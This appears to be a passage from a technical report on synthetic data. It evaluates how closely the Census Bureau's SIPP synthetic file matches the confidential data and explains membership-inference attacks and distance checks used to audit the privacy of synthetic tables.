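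Stanley and Totty measured the error in each statistic as the gap between the synthetic and confidential results, divided by the confidential result. The median error was 8% for descriptive statistics, such as averages and ratios, and 24% for regression estimates. Without one analysis of disability benefits, the regression figure falls to 12%. Median earnings were almost identical in the two files. Mean earnings matched less well, probably because they depend on extreme values, which a generator tends to distort.

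A researcher who plans to request validation may care more about whether an effect exists and its direction than about its exact size. Stanley and Totty compared 94 regression estimates on this basis. The sign agreed in 79% of them. The statistical conclusion agreed in 63%, meaning that both files showed a significant effect in the same direction or neither showed one. In 33%, a relationship that was significant in the confidential file was not significant in the synthetic file. In about 2%, the synthetic file showed a significant relationship that the confidential file did not, and in another 2% it reversed the direction of a significant relationship.

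Stanley and Totty find it reassuring that spurious and reversed results were so rare, but a count from their regression tables is more mixed.

| | Significant in synthetic file | Not significant in synthetic file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant in confidential file | 54 (2 reversed) | 31 | 85 |
| Not significant in confidential file | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 56 | 38 | 94 |

Of the 56 estimates that were significant in the synthetic file, 52 held up against the confidential file. Nonsignificant results were usually misleading, since 31 of 38 were significant in the confidential file. Spurious results were rare partly because Stanley and Totty mostly tested well-known relationships. Only nine of the 94 estimates were not significant in the confidential file, and two of those were significant in the synthetic file. Researchers exploring new ideas test many relationships that turn out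 not to exist, so they could expect more spurious results.

The 63% also averages over very different analyses. Just over half the estimates come from two sets of regressions that use only variables in the file, one to explain how much people earn and the other whose earnings are missing. The conclusions agreed for 41 of the 48 estimates from these regressions and 18 of the 46 others.

### Where the synthetic file failed

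The table shows some of the results. "n.s." marks estimates that were not statistically significant.

| What the analysis estimates | Confidential file | Synthetic file |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings per year of school, comparing different people | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| Extra earnings per year of school, following the same people over time | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Extra earnings per year of school, using quarter of birth | 22% | 12% (n.s.) |
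| Change in the chance of having earnings after receiving disability benefits | −28 points | −2 points |
| Change in teenagers' wages when the minimum wage rises by 10% | +4% | −0.5% (n.s.) |
| Change in earnings after becoming eligible for the Vietnam War draft | −11.4% | −11.7% |

Many of the failures involve changes over a person's life. Economists often compare the same person at different times so that fixed traits such as talent cannot distort the result. The generator modelled each year's earnings, using the previous year's as an input, but it did not directly model the change between years.

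A generator can get each year right and still get the changes wrong. If earnings have the same standard deviation σ in two years, and a correlation of ρ between them, then the standard deviation of the change is

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

If σ is $20,000 and the real correlation is 0.9, the change has a standard deviation of about $8,900. If the generator weakens the correlation to 0.7, the standard deviation rises to about $15,500, even though the average and spread within each year stay the same. Stanley and Totty found excess movement of this kind. The median standard deviation of each person's earnings over time was $7,820 in the confidential file but $11,110 in the synthetic one.

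The extra movement hides real effects. When Stanley and Totty followed the same people over time, the synthetic file understated the return to a year of school by 45%, against 11% when they compared different people. They also tried ten models of schooling that were more elaborate and depended on within-person change. They found a significant positive return with all ten in the confidential file, but with only one in the synthetic file.

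In the disability result, the synthetic estimate understates the fall in the chance of having earnings by a factor of 13. The comparison of signs and significance still counts this result as a success because both files show a significant fall.

Synthetic estimates matched the confidential ones least well in models that used outside data merged in after synthesis. To study minimum wages, for example, a researcher adds each state's minimum wage to the file by matching on state and year. Across models of this type, Stanley and Totty found almost no association between the synthetic and confidential estimates. They attribute this to the generator not having used the outside data. That can't be the whole explanation for minimum wages, because state and year together determine the minimum wage, and the file contains both. If the generator had preserved the differences in teenage earnings between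 states in each year, the merged file would still show how those earnings vary with the minimum wage. The generator presumably smoothed away many of those differences.

### Congeniality

Statisticians call a generator's model and a user's model congenial if they make the same assumptions. If the generator leaves out a relationship, no analysis of the synthetic data can recover it, so a user's model that fits the real data well may still fail on the synthetic data.

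Economists have used quarter of birth to estimate how schooling affects earnings. American pupils born early in the year used to reach the legal leaving age after slightly less schooling, for reasons that had nothing to do with ability. In the confidential file, men born in the second quarter had 0.07 more years of school than men born in the first. In the synthetic file the gap was only 0.005, because the model for education did not use the birth date from administrative records. Because the gap was so small, the standard error of the estimated effect on earnings was seven times as large as in the confidential file.

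Users cannot easily predict such failures because the Bureau withheld many details of its models, so that nobody could use them to reconstruct records or link the synthetic file to the public survey files. In their later chapter, Stanley and Totty suggest publishing information about the models so that researchers can judge whether a planned analysis fits them. They also discuss verification, in which the agency reports only how similar the synthetic and confidential results are. Verification still takes staff time and reveals some information.

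The synthetic and confidential estimates for the Vietnam draft lottery are nearly the same. This is surprising because eligibility depended on a man's exact birthday and the analysis follows individuals over time. Stanley and Totty consider the result particularly encouraging. But the share of men eligible also differed between lottery years, so the generator might have reproduced the estimate from differences in earnings growth between birth cohorts, without preserving any effect of exact birthdays.

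Validation has also revealed an effect that was missing from the synthetic file. Marianne Bertrand and two co-authors studied the share of a couple's income that the wife earns. In the confidential file, the number of couples dropped sharply at the point where the wife begins to earn more than her husband. The synthetic file showed fewer couples above that point than below it, but no sudden drop. They learned of the drop only because they requested validation. A researcher who sees no effect in the synthetic file may abandon the idea before requesting validation, which would often be a mistake because so many missing effects turned out to be real.

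### Combining several synthetic copies

When an agency releases several synthetic copies, the user runs the analysis on every copy and averages the estimates. The standard error must then reflect two kinds of uncertainty: the uncertainty that the real sample already had and the randomness that the generator added. For m partially synthetic copies, Reiter's combining rule gives the total variance as

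T = ū + b/m.

Here ū is the average of the squared standard errors from the copies, and b is the variance of the estimates across copies. Suppose the estimated return to a year of school is 8%, 9%, 9% and 10% in four copies, each with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points.

1. The combined estimate is the average, 9%.
2. The average squared standard error, ū, is 0.6², or 0.36.
3. The estimates differ from their average by −1, 0, 0 and 1, so b = (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.
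4. The total variance is T = 0.36 + 0.67/4, or about 0.53, and the standard error is its square root, about 0.73.

A user who analysed a single copy and ignored the synthesis would report 0.6, which is too confident.

The SIPP file needs a version of the rule that Reiter published in 2004. The 16 files of the 2006 release came from four completed versions of the source data. Files from the same completed version share its guesses about the missing answers, so treating all 16 as independent would make the results look too certain. For m completed versions with r synthetic files each, the nested rule is

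T = ū + (1 + 1/m)B − w/r,

where B is the variance between the averages of the m groups, and w is the average variance within a group. The last term corrects for the synthesis noise that B already contains. Version 7 has only four files, because staff left the gaps in place and had the generator reproduce them. The Bureau still recommends the 2004 method, and Stanley and Totty used it.

No combining rule can correct a bias in the generator. If every copy comes from a model that omits a relationship, all the copies will be wrong in the same direction. They may also agree closely, which makes b small and the combined result look precise. The synthetic estimate for disability benefits has a 95% confidence interval from about −3.1 to −1.1 percentage points, while the confidential estimate is −28. Across all the regressions, the synthetic intervals were on average nearly twice as wide as the confidential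 ones, yet they contained the confidential estimate only 35% of the time, compared with the 95% or more expected from an unbiased generator.

### Measuring usefulness

Confidence interval overlap compares the two files on one analysis at a time. Suppose the confidence interval for some effect runs from 8 to 10 in the confidential file and from 9 to 13 in the synthetic file. They share the range from 9 to 10, which is half of the confidential interval and a quarter of the synthetic one. A common version of the measure averages the two shares, which gives 37.5% here. Stanley and Totty report only the share of the confidential interval, which averaged 33%. In 48% of cases the two intervals did not overlap.

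The measure can be too strict when samples are large, because large samples produce very narrow intervals. In one of Stanley and Totty's regressions, people who had finished high school earned more than those who had not, by 38% in the confidential file and 49% in the synthetic file. The intervals do not overlap, though for many purposes the conclusion is the same.

It can also be too generous. In the quarter-of-birth analysis, the confidential interval for the return to a year of school runs from about 7% to 37%, and the synthetic interval from about −95% to +119%. The synthetic interval covers all of the confidential one, so the version that Stanley and Totty use gives a perfect score to an estimate too imprecise to be of any use. Averaging the two shares would lower the score to about 57%, which still seems high.

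The propensity score test compares the files as a whole. A tester mixes real and synthetic records and trains a classifier to estimate the probability that each record is synthetic. If the classifier can't tell them apart, it gives every record the same probability, equal to the share c of synthetic records in the mixture. The usual score is

pMSE = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − c)²,

where N is the number of records and pᵢ is the estimated probability for record i. With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, c is 0.5. The score is then 0 if the classifier finds no difference and 0.25 if it separates the records perfectly. If it gives half the records 0.6 and the other half 0.4, the score is 0.01. A flexible classifier can find chance differences even between two real samples, so the tester should compare the score with what chance alone would produce.

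A good score depends on what the tester gave the classifier. If each row holds one person's earnings in one year, the classifier cannot detect that earnings vary too much from year to year. A simple model of husbands' and wives' separate earnings would probably miss the sudden drop that Bertrand and her co-authors found. The test also cannot cover outside data that a user has not yet merged in, and a serious failure in a small group barely changes an average over the whole file. An exact copy of the source data would score a perfect 0, so a good score is not evidence of privacy.

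### Other synthetic files at the Bureau

The Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database covers business establishments instead of people. Its makers modelled year-to-year changes within each establishment, which Stanley and Totty think might have improved the SIPP file. It is less clear whether this made the business data more reliable for research. The Census Bureau warns in *Analytic Validity* that it has not fully validated the database, because checking every relationship between the variables was not feasible. Like the SIPP file, the database comes with no guarantee for results that staff have not checked.

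Its validation service follows much the same procedure. Researchers submit SAS or Stata programs that run without errors on the synthetic data, and a disclosure officer reviews the confidential results before the Bureau releases them. In *Validating Results*, the Census Bureau warns of "large delays" because of limited resources. It last revised that guidance in January 2023, so there is weaker evidence that this service still runs than there is for the SIPP service.

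Stanley and Totty counted every difference from the confidential file as an error, although survey answers and administrative records contain mistakes of their own. They expect future synthetic data to be at least as accurate as the SIPP file, since newer generators, such as those based on decision trees, can be more accurate. Their prediction has some early support. Freiman, Totty and Dajani, in *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, report that a prototype preserved the statistical conclusion in 90% of cases, compared with 94% for the survey's ordinary public file. The Bureau also alters that file to protect respondents, so it is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. But the American Community Survey does not follow the same people from year to year, so the test did not cover the kind of analysis on which the SIPP file did badly.

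## Membership attacks on synthetic tables

The Census Bureau did not test whether an outsider could discover who was in the SIPP source data. By 2020, companies were selling generators that drew each record anew, so an attacker had no one-to-one match to look for. The companies also promised more than the Bureau had. Hazy advertised data that carries through "all of the statistical properties, patterns and correlations" of the original, and other promoters said synthetic data contain no personal data. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, tested whether generated tables could be both useful and resistant to attack.

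The study used five generators. IndHist counts how often each value occurs in a column and draws values for each column separately. BayNet fits a Bayesian network, in which each column could depend on one other in this study. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network adapted to tables. PrivBayes and PATE-GAN are designed to be differentially private, but the available software for both had faults that broke the guarantee.

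Stadler and colleagues took their source data from two public files. Adult covers 45,222 people from the 1994 US census, and Texas contains 50,000 hospital records from 2013. In the main experiments, each generator received 1,000 records and produced 1,000 synthetic ones. The attacks targeted ten people in each file, five chosen at random and five chosen by hand because they had a rare category or an extreme value, such as an unusually large hospital bill.

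They measured protection separately for each target. Over many runs, the attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An attacker who receives the real table can simply look the target up, so the advantage is 1. The privacy gain from releasing synthetic data instead is

privacy gain = 1 − (true positive rate − false positive rate).

If the attacker answers "in" in 70% of the runs that include Carla, the vet from the invented clinic, and in 40% of those that do not, the advantage is 0.3 and the privacy gain is 0.7. A gain of 1 means that the attacker learned nothing about her membership from the synthetic table, and a gain of 0 means that the attacker learned as much as the real table would have revealed.

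### How a shadow-model attack works

The attacker has Carla's record, the released table and the generator's software, but not the trained generator itself. The attack has six steps.

1. The attacker collects records of similar people. Stadler and colleagues allowed 10,000 from the same population.
2. The attacker draws training sets as large as the real source data, runs the generator on each, and labels the resulting tables "out".
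3. The attacker adds Carla's record to the same training sets, runs the generator again, and labels these tables "in".
4. The attacker reduces every table to a list of numbers, called features.
5. A classifier learns to tell the "in" lists from the "out" lists.
6. The attacker computes the same features for the released table, and the classifier guesses whether Carla was in its source data.

The fourth step is necessary because a table with 1,000 rows and 18 columns holds 18,000 values, and hardly any of them depend on Carla. Stadler and colleagues tried three sets of features: summary statistics such as means and variances, the frequency of each value in each column, and the correlations between columns. An attack can succeed only if the target's record changes one of the features and the generator preserves that change.

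The five random targets had a privacy gain close to 1, but the outliers had much lower gains. With summary statistics as features, four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8 under all three generators without formal protection. One of them had a gain below 0.005 under CTGAN, so releasing the synthetic table was about as risky for that patient as releasing the real one.

It was hard to predict who would be exposed. On Adult, the lowest gain under IndHist was 0.64 when the attacker used summary statistics. When the attacker used correlations, it fell below 0.32 and a different person was the most exposed. This is odd because IndHist draws its columns separately and should not preserve correlations. One possible reason is that a rare category can appear in the synthetic table only if somebody in the source data had it, and its presence would also affect the correlation features.

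Testing ten targets per file is enough to refute the claim that synthetic records protect everyone, though the sample is too small to estimate how many people a release would expose.

### Counting partial matches

Means and correlations describe the whole table, so one person's record barely changes them. Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022) proposed features built around the target in *TAPAS*, a toolbox of attacks from the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's Office for National Statistics. The attacker picks random subsets of the target's attributes and counts the synthetic rows that match the target on each subset.

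Suppose Carla's clinic has 1,000 patients and releases 1,000 synthetic rows. At most one other patient is a vet, and that vet lives outside Harwick. The attacker runs the generator many times with and without Carla's record and gets the averages below. All the numbers are invented.

| Rows that match Carla on | Average without her | Average with her | Released table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 200 | 201 | 194 |
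| Age | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Occupation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Town and occupation | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Town, occupation and age | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the generator preserves a count, Carla's presence raises it by about one. That is far too small a change to notice in the total number of Harwick rows, which varies by about 13 from run to run by chance. But Harwick vets are so rare that one more makes a large difference. If such counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, a table with two Harwick vets is about 45 times as likely with Carla in the source data as without her.

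The released table has no row with Carla's age, town and occupation, so a search for copies of her record would find nothing. The evidence that her record was in the training data comes from two rows that each partly resemble it. A classifier can combine thousands of counts of such rows, most of which are nearly useless alone.

Houssiau and colleagues compared this counting attack with the earlier one by Stadler and colleagues on a public sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales. The attacker knew 499 of the 500 source records and had to decide which of two people was the 500th. The counting attack reached an AUC of 0.70, and the earlier attack reached 0.63. The generator was differentially private (ε = 10), which made it a harder target than an ordinary generator.

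### Choosing whom to attack

Shadow-model attacks are slow because the attacker must start again for each target. In *Achilles' Heels*, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023) needed 1.5 to 6 hours per person and estimated that testing everyone in a table of 1,000 could take 250 days. Testers therefore attack only a few people, and the result depends on which ones they choose.

Stadler and colleagues had looked for rare values. Houssiau and colleagues multiplied together how common each of a person's values was and took the person with the lowest product. Both methods can miss someone whose values are unusual only in combination. Plenty of people are 19 and plenty are widowed, but a 19-year-old widow stands out. Meeus and colleagues instead measured how isolated each record is:

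V(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k,

where d₁ to d_k are the distances from record x to its k nearest neighbours in the source data. They used k = 5 and attacked the ten records with the highest scores. For each target they trained 4,000 shadow generators and used up to 100,000 counts as features. The table shows the average AUC of the same attack on targets chosen in four ways. Synthpop is a widely used generator that draws one column at a time with decision trees.

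| How the tester chose the targets | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rare value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest product of frequencies | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Most isolated | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Under the same attack on the UK census data, the BayNet generator looks almost safe when the tester picks people at random but clearly unsafe when the tester picks people with isolated records.

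Isolation is still an imperfect guide to which records are vulnerable. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) attacked all 1,000 records in one of these settings, BayNet on Adult, using synthetic tables that had passed the usual distance checks. It reports an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200. Many of them were not among the 100 most isolated, so an audit limited to isolated records would undercount the people at risk.

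### Comparing densities

An attacker may not know which generator made a table. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, developed an attack called DOMIAS that needs only the synthetic table and a reference set of real records from a similar population. It scores a target x by the ratio

p_G(x) / p_R(x),

where p_G is the density of synthetic records around x and p_R is the density of real ones. Suppose 5% of synthetic patients and 5% of real patients resemble Ana, the clinic's 34-year-old teacher. Her ratio is 1, so the attacker learns nothing. If 0.2% of synthetic patients resemble Carla but only 0.05% of real ones do, her ratio is 4. The generator has produced too many people like her, probably because it fitted her record too closely.

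Many earlier attacks used only the synthetic density, so they would have rated Ana as the likelier member simply because there are more people like her. This made people in sparse regions look safe when they were often the most exposed. Changing the units, for example by replacing incomes with their logarithms, also changes the density but not the ratio.

Van Breugel and colleagues tried the attack on private records of about 40,000 heart failure patients. It worked much better against a minority who took a particular type of blood pressure drug than against patients in general, yet that minority appeared safer than average under most of the older attacks. In a separate test on California housing data, the attack became stronger when the generator trained for longer or on fewer records, since both encourage overfitting. With large training sets, the attack's AUC fell almost to 0.5, although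 the researchers warn that this average could hide accurate attacks on a few individuals.

### The MIDST challenge

By the middle of the decade, developers were using diffusion models, best known for generating images, to make synthetic tables. They train a model by adding random noise to real records and having it predict the noise. To generate a record, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Developers had mostly checked the privacy of these tables with distance measures or simple attacks.

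The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, organised a public competition in membership attacks on synthetic tables, described in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026). The organisers trained each generative model on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Contestants received the training data of 30 models to practise on. For 20 other models, they were given equal numbers of members (records used in training) and non-members, and had to pick out the members. Some tracks provided only the synthetic data, while others also provided the trained model. The score was the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, so guessing would score 10%.

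There were 71 participants and more than 700 submissions. One team, from Carnegie Mellon University, won every track.

| What the attacker had | One table | Several linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |
| Synthetic data and the trained model | 46% | 35% |

*Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning method. A diffusion model usually predicts the noise added to a record more accurately if it trained on that record, so a small error suggests membership. A leading attack on image generators uses a version of this idea, but it did hardly better than guessing on tables. Wu and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on which random noise they added. With one fixed noise pattern, the AUC on single tables was about 0.67. They then measured the error under 300 noise patterns at seven noise levels and gave all 2,100 numbers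 to a small neural network, which raised the AUC to 0.79. When they had no access to the model, they trained their own on the released synthetic data and measured its errors instead.

The results of attacks that use only the synthetic data matter most for an agency that publishes a table and keeps its generator private. A true positive rate of 25% is a real but modest leak. If half the candidates are members, about 71% of those the attacker labels as members are correctly identified.

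The competition may have understated the risk to the most exposed people, because it averaged its score over all test records rather than only the isolated ones. It also tested transactions individually. The bank's 5,300 clients made about a million transactions, nearly 200 each, so finding that one was in the training data does not necessarily reveal a secret about the client. An attacker who knew many of a client's transactions could presumably combine their scores, but the competition did not test this.

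Attack scores were lower for linked tables, even though the links should give an attacker more information. A client's loans and cards, for example, could help identify a transaction. According to *Finding Connections*, nobody has yet shown an attack that exploits the links effectively, so the lower scores are not evidence that linked tables are safer. Generators based on language models may have a further weakness because they write each record as text before software converts it into a row. *When Tables Leak* (2025) warns that attacks designed for finished tables miss that stage. In the tests reported by *Synth-MIA* (2025), RealTabFormer, which uses a language model's architecture, had the highest average risk of the generators tested.

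### Synthetic data against older anonymisation

Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic tables leak, and also that they offer no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods, which alter or delete real rows. For comparison, they followed a procedure described by NHS England. The procedure merges categories, blurs dates and places, deletes rows with rare values, caps large numbers and enforces k-anonymity, here with groups of at least ten.

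On privacy alone, synthetic data often did better than the older procedure. The older procedure gave two of the five Texas outliers a gain of at least 0.8, probably because it tended to delete their rows, but the other three had gains of 0.3 or less under at least one attack. In the attack with summary statistics, BayNet raised the lowest gain for those three to at least 0.48, though it protected one of the other two patients less well than the older procedure did. When the attacker tried to infer how long a patient had stayed in hospital, synthetic data gave all five outliers almost perfect protection, while the older procedure gave three of them a gain of 0.2 or less.

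The argument against synthetic data is therefore about its usefulness. Stadler and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a patient's risk of death, sorted into five categories. With 1,000 records, accuracy was slightly lower after training on the anonymised data (70.5%) or BayNet's synthetic data (68.0%) than on the real data (72.2%). Accommodation charges were far less accurate in the synthetic data, where they averaged more than $200,000, compared with about $10,000 in the real data.

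Much of that error came from the generator's setup. Its range of possible charges came from other records, to avoid revealing the real maximum. BayNet sorted the charges into 25 bins, so a wide range probably put most patients in one bin many times wider than a typical bill. When the generator took the range from its own source data, the error fell from about $215,000 to $9,000, but most of the outliers lost their protection. The remaining error was still nearly as large as the true average.

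The argument is strongest for the study of unusual cases, such as fraud or rare diseases. Adding one outlier to the real data could change a classifier's accuracy on similar patients by 30 percentage points or more. The older procedure preserved this influence for patients whose rows it kept, but BayNet largely removed it. A generator cannot both hide whether an outlier was present and let that outlier strongly affect the results. Ordinary averages and predictions involve no such direct conflict, so a better generator might outperform those tested.

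In *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, Sarmin and colleagues (2024) disputed how the attack was set up and repeated the comparison using existing membership attacks. They found that protection followed a predictable trend for generators designed for privacy, whereas Stadler and colleagues had called it unpredictable. A trend across privacy settings is useful to a publisher, but it does not show which people an ordinary generator will expose.

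*ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. All three researchers work for Aindo, which has its own proprietary generator. The paper mainly introduces a privacy test that needs less computation, but it also compares ten generators with an older anonymisation method and reports that some of the generators achieved a better trade-off. The table shows some of the results. The attack columns give the AUC of a shadow-model attack on the most isolated record. The detection columns give the AUC of a classifier that tries to tell synthetic rows from real ones, where 0.5 means that it cannot.

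| Generator | Attack, Adult | Attack, UK census | Attack, California | Detection, Adult | Detection, UK census | Detection, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aindo | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Synthpop | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| BayNet | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| CTGAN | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

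Aindo's generator was as realistic as Synthpop on the Adult dataset and leaked less about the isolated record. On the California housing data, it was less realistic and leaked slightly more. Small differences mean little, because Scassola and colleagues ran the shadow-model attack on their own generator only once per dataset to limit computation. To their credit, they published the highest attack AUC in the table, 0.88.

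These results do not overturn the conclusion of Stadler and colleagues, because Scassola and colleagues compared the generators with a different older method, which adds random noise to each column separately. This preserves the distribution within each column but weakens the relationships between columns, making the rows easy to detect as unreal. They did not test merging categories or deleting rare rows. They also measured realism mostly on 10,000 records and privacy on 1,000, so the two sets of figures describe different releases.

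Whether synthetic data does better than added noise depends on the generator. Van Breugel and colleagues report that in a 2020 competition, adding noise usually did better than synthetic data. In their own test on the California data, noise did better than CTGAN and PATE-GAN but not better than PrivBayes or two other generators.

The general claim that synthetic data are no better than older anonymisation is therefore too strong, as is the claim that modern generators have settled the matter. A fair test would apply current generators and the older methods of merging and deletion to the same records, then attack the most exposed people. Both sides agree that there is a trade-off between privacy and data quality. Scassola and colleagues found that every generator without a significant privacy risk produced poor data.

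### Are such attackers realistic?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, argue that membership attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions. They also argue that agencies that rely on these attacks overestimate the risk and damage their data with needlessly strong defences. The attacks above do assume an attacker with a lot of computing power and data. Scassola and colleagues ran the generator 1,200 times for each target and needed about 20 to 75 times as much data as the table they were testing contained. Shadow-model attacks took 865 of the 882 computing hours behind their published results.

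Computing time is mainly an obstacle for an auditor, who has to check many people, whereas a neighbour who wants to know about Carla has to attack only her record. In the tests by Scassola and colleagues, Synthpop took at most about six seconds to produce a table of 1,000 records, so 1,200 runs would take about two hours on a single machine. Aindo's slower generator would need about two days.

A publisher also can't rely on attackers lacking similar data. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that a publisher controls its own records but not what others collect from the same population. They found that reference data from a moderately different population still helped the attack.

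TAPAS assumes that the attacker knows the generator and its settings, which *Synth-MIA* calls unrealistic. Houssiau and colleagues defend the assumption as good security practice, since protection should not depend on keeping the method secret. Secrecy also disadvantages honest users, as with the SIPP Synthetic Beta. In any case, DOMIAS works without knowledge of the generator.

An audit should therefore grant the attacker all three advantages. A publisher cannot recall a table after someone has downloaded it, and later attackers may have better methods and more data. Meeus and colleagues add that European data protection law requires a publisher to consider the protection of everyone in the data, not just the average person. If a strong attacker fails against the most exposed people, the publisher has some evidence of safety.

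The objection is stronger against using an audit's success rate to predict how often real attacks would succeed. The attacker in these tests already has the target's whole record and usually learns only whether it was in the source data, and membership is not always sensitive. Most tests also use a set of candidate records in which half are members. If only 1% were members, an attack as good as the winning MIDST entry that used only synthetic data would be right about 2.5% of the time when it labeled a record a member, instead of 71%.

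The size of the table also affects the risk. Most of the shadow-model results above come from tables of only 1,000 records, where one person has far more influence than in a national file. These results don't measure the risk of a much larger release, so its publisher would have to rerun the attack at that size.

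## Distance checks that pass data which attacks can expose

Shadow-model attacks can take hours of computing for each person, so many publishers use a faster test before releasing a synthetic table. They measure how close its rows are to the source records, and compare that with how close other real people's records are to the source records. For a table of 1,000 records, this took Scassola and colleagues less than a fifth of a second. The Census Bureau also used distances, but its staff knew which person each SIPP record was based on, so they could count correct matches, which don't exist when a generator draws every record from scratch.

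### The usual check

The distance to closest record, or DCR, is the gap between a synthetic row s and its nearest neighbour in the source data D:

DCR(s) = min dist(s, x), taken over all records x in D.

The distance usually combines the differences in the numerical columns with the number of categorical columns where the two records differ. A small DCR proves little by itself because different people can have similar records, so the tester needs a holdout for comparison.

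1. Before training the generator, the tester sets some real records aside as the holdout.
2. For each synthetic row, the tester finds the distance to the nearest source record.
3. The tester does the same for each holdout record.
4. In each list, the tester finds the 5th percentile, the distance that only the closest 5% of records fall below.
5. The file passes if the synthetic figure is at least as large as the holdout figure.

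Suppose the 5th percentile of distance to the source records is 0.30 for the holdout and 0.35 for the synthetic rows. The file passes because, by this measure, the synthetic rows are farther from the source records than the real holdout records are.

Testers often add two more checks. The nearest neighbour distance ratio is a synthetic row's distance to its nearest source record divided by its distance to the second nearest. A row that lies 0.1 from one record and 1.0 from the next has a ratio of 0.1, which suggests that it is close to a person whose record is unlike the others. A row among many similar records has a ratio close to 1. The tester again compares the 5th percentiles. The identical match share is the proportion of synthetic rows that exactly match a source record, and it should be no higher than the proportion of holdout records that do.

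These checks have no standard form. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the vendor Gretel.ai, lists several variants in industrial use. One counts the synthetic rows that lie closer to a source record than to a holdout record. According to the review, a share of 50% or less means that the file gives an attacker no information about who was in the source data, but a count of distances cannot establish that. The review also describes a simulated attack that labels a record as part of the source data if a synthetic row lies close enough to it. The file is graded "Poor" when the attack's precision and accuracy both reach 0.8, so a file open to an attack with 79% accuracy would still get a better grade.

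A test based on the 5th percentile can miss copies of source records. In a table of 1,000 rows, the 5th percentile falls at about the 50th-closest row, so a generator could output 49 slightly altered source records and still pass all three checks.

### A leak far from the record

A file can also expose someone even if it contains nothing close to a copy of their record. In this example, the five invented clinic patients are the entire source data, and Carla is the only vet the clinic could have treated. The distance between two rows is the difference in age divided by 50, plus 1 for each mismatch in town, occupation or treatment. The generator produces the following rows.

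| Age | Town | Occupation | Treated for | Distance to nearest patient | Distance to Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Penby | Vet | Alcohol | 1.12 (David) | 2.44 |
| 40 | Harwick | Driver | Alcohol | 1.10 (David) | 2.42 |
| 50 | Harwick | Teacher | Opioids | 1.22 (Carla) | 1.22 |
| 24 | Penby | Teacher | Cannabis | 1.10 (Ewa) | 3.74 |
| 37 | Penby | Driver | Opioids | 1.16 (David, Ewa) | 2.48 |

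The clinic held back some other real patients, including a 46-year-old Penby driver treated for alcohol, who is 0.02 from David. With so few records, the 5th percentile is in effect the smallest distance, so the file passes easily. It also passes the companion checks, because no row copies a patient and the lowest ratio of nearest to second-nearest distance is 0.50, compared with about 0.015 for the Penby driver.

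Yet the first row reveals that Carla was a patient. This generator can only write occupations that it found in the source data, so "vet" could not appear unless her record was there. The row has the wrong age, town and treatment, and two other rows are closer to her record. Her occupation identifies her, but the distance formula gives it no more weight than her town.

*The DCR Delusion*, a study from Imperial College London and University College London, found the same leak in the Adult census data. Only one person in Adult has "Holland-Netherlands" as their country of origin. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic files when CTGAN trained on this person's record, and in none when it didn't. The study's attack reached an AUC of 0.94 on this person, its highest for any record with any of the older generators tested. Searching each file for the country would do about as well, with an AUC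 of 0.96. Every file passed all three checks.

Merging rare categories, or checking for values that only one person has, would deal with this leak. But a combination of common values can also cause a leak. The agency would need to think of each such pattern in advance, whereas a shadow-model attack learns them from examples.

### Files that passed

*The DCR Delusion* ran the checks on more than 10,000 synthetic datasets from three older generators (IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN). Each generator was trained on three sources: Adult, a UK census sample, and marketing records from a Portuguese bank. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed all three checks. The only failures were BayNet datasets, 12% of those based on the UK census and 0.4% of those based on the bank records.

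The researchers then attacked the 100 most isolated people in each combination with an improved version of the counting attack. In most combinations the AUC reached 0.6 for a substantial share of these people, and for some it exceeded 0.8. Removing the 12% of BayNet's census files that had failed the checks did not meaningfully change the attack's success.

The risk extended beyond isolated people. In the combination of BayNet and Adult, where the researchers attacked everyone, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 20% of people. With 1,000 test runs per person, chance would typically move an AUC by only about 0.02, so luck cannot explain this result. All the datasets from this combination still passed the distance check at every cut-off from 0 to the 10th percentile.

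So many datasets pass partly because unrealistic data pass easily. IndHist draws each column separately, so it produces combinations that no real person has. In tests by Scassola and colleagues, a classifier could tell CTGAN's Adult rows from real ones almost perfectly. Such rows tend to lie far from every real record, including the source records, even if they leak information in other ways. A tester who compares them with a holdout can therefore mistake a lack of realism for privacy.

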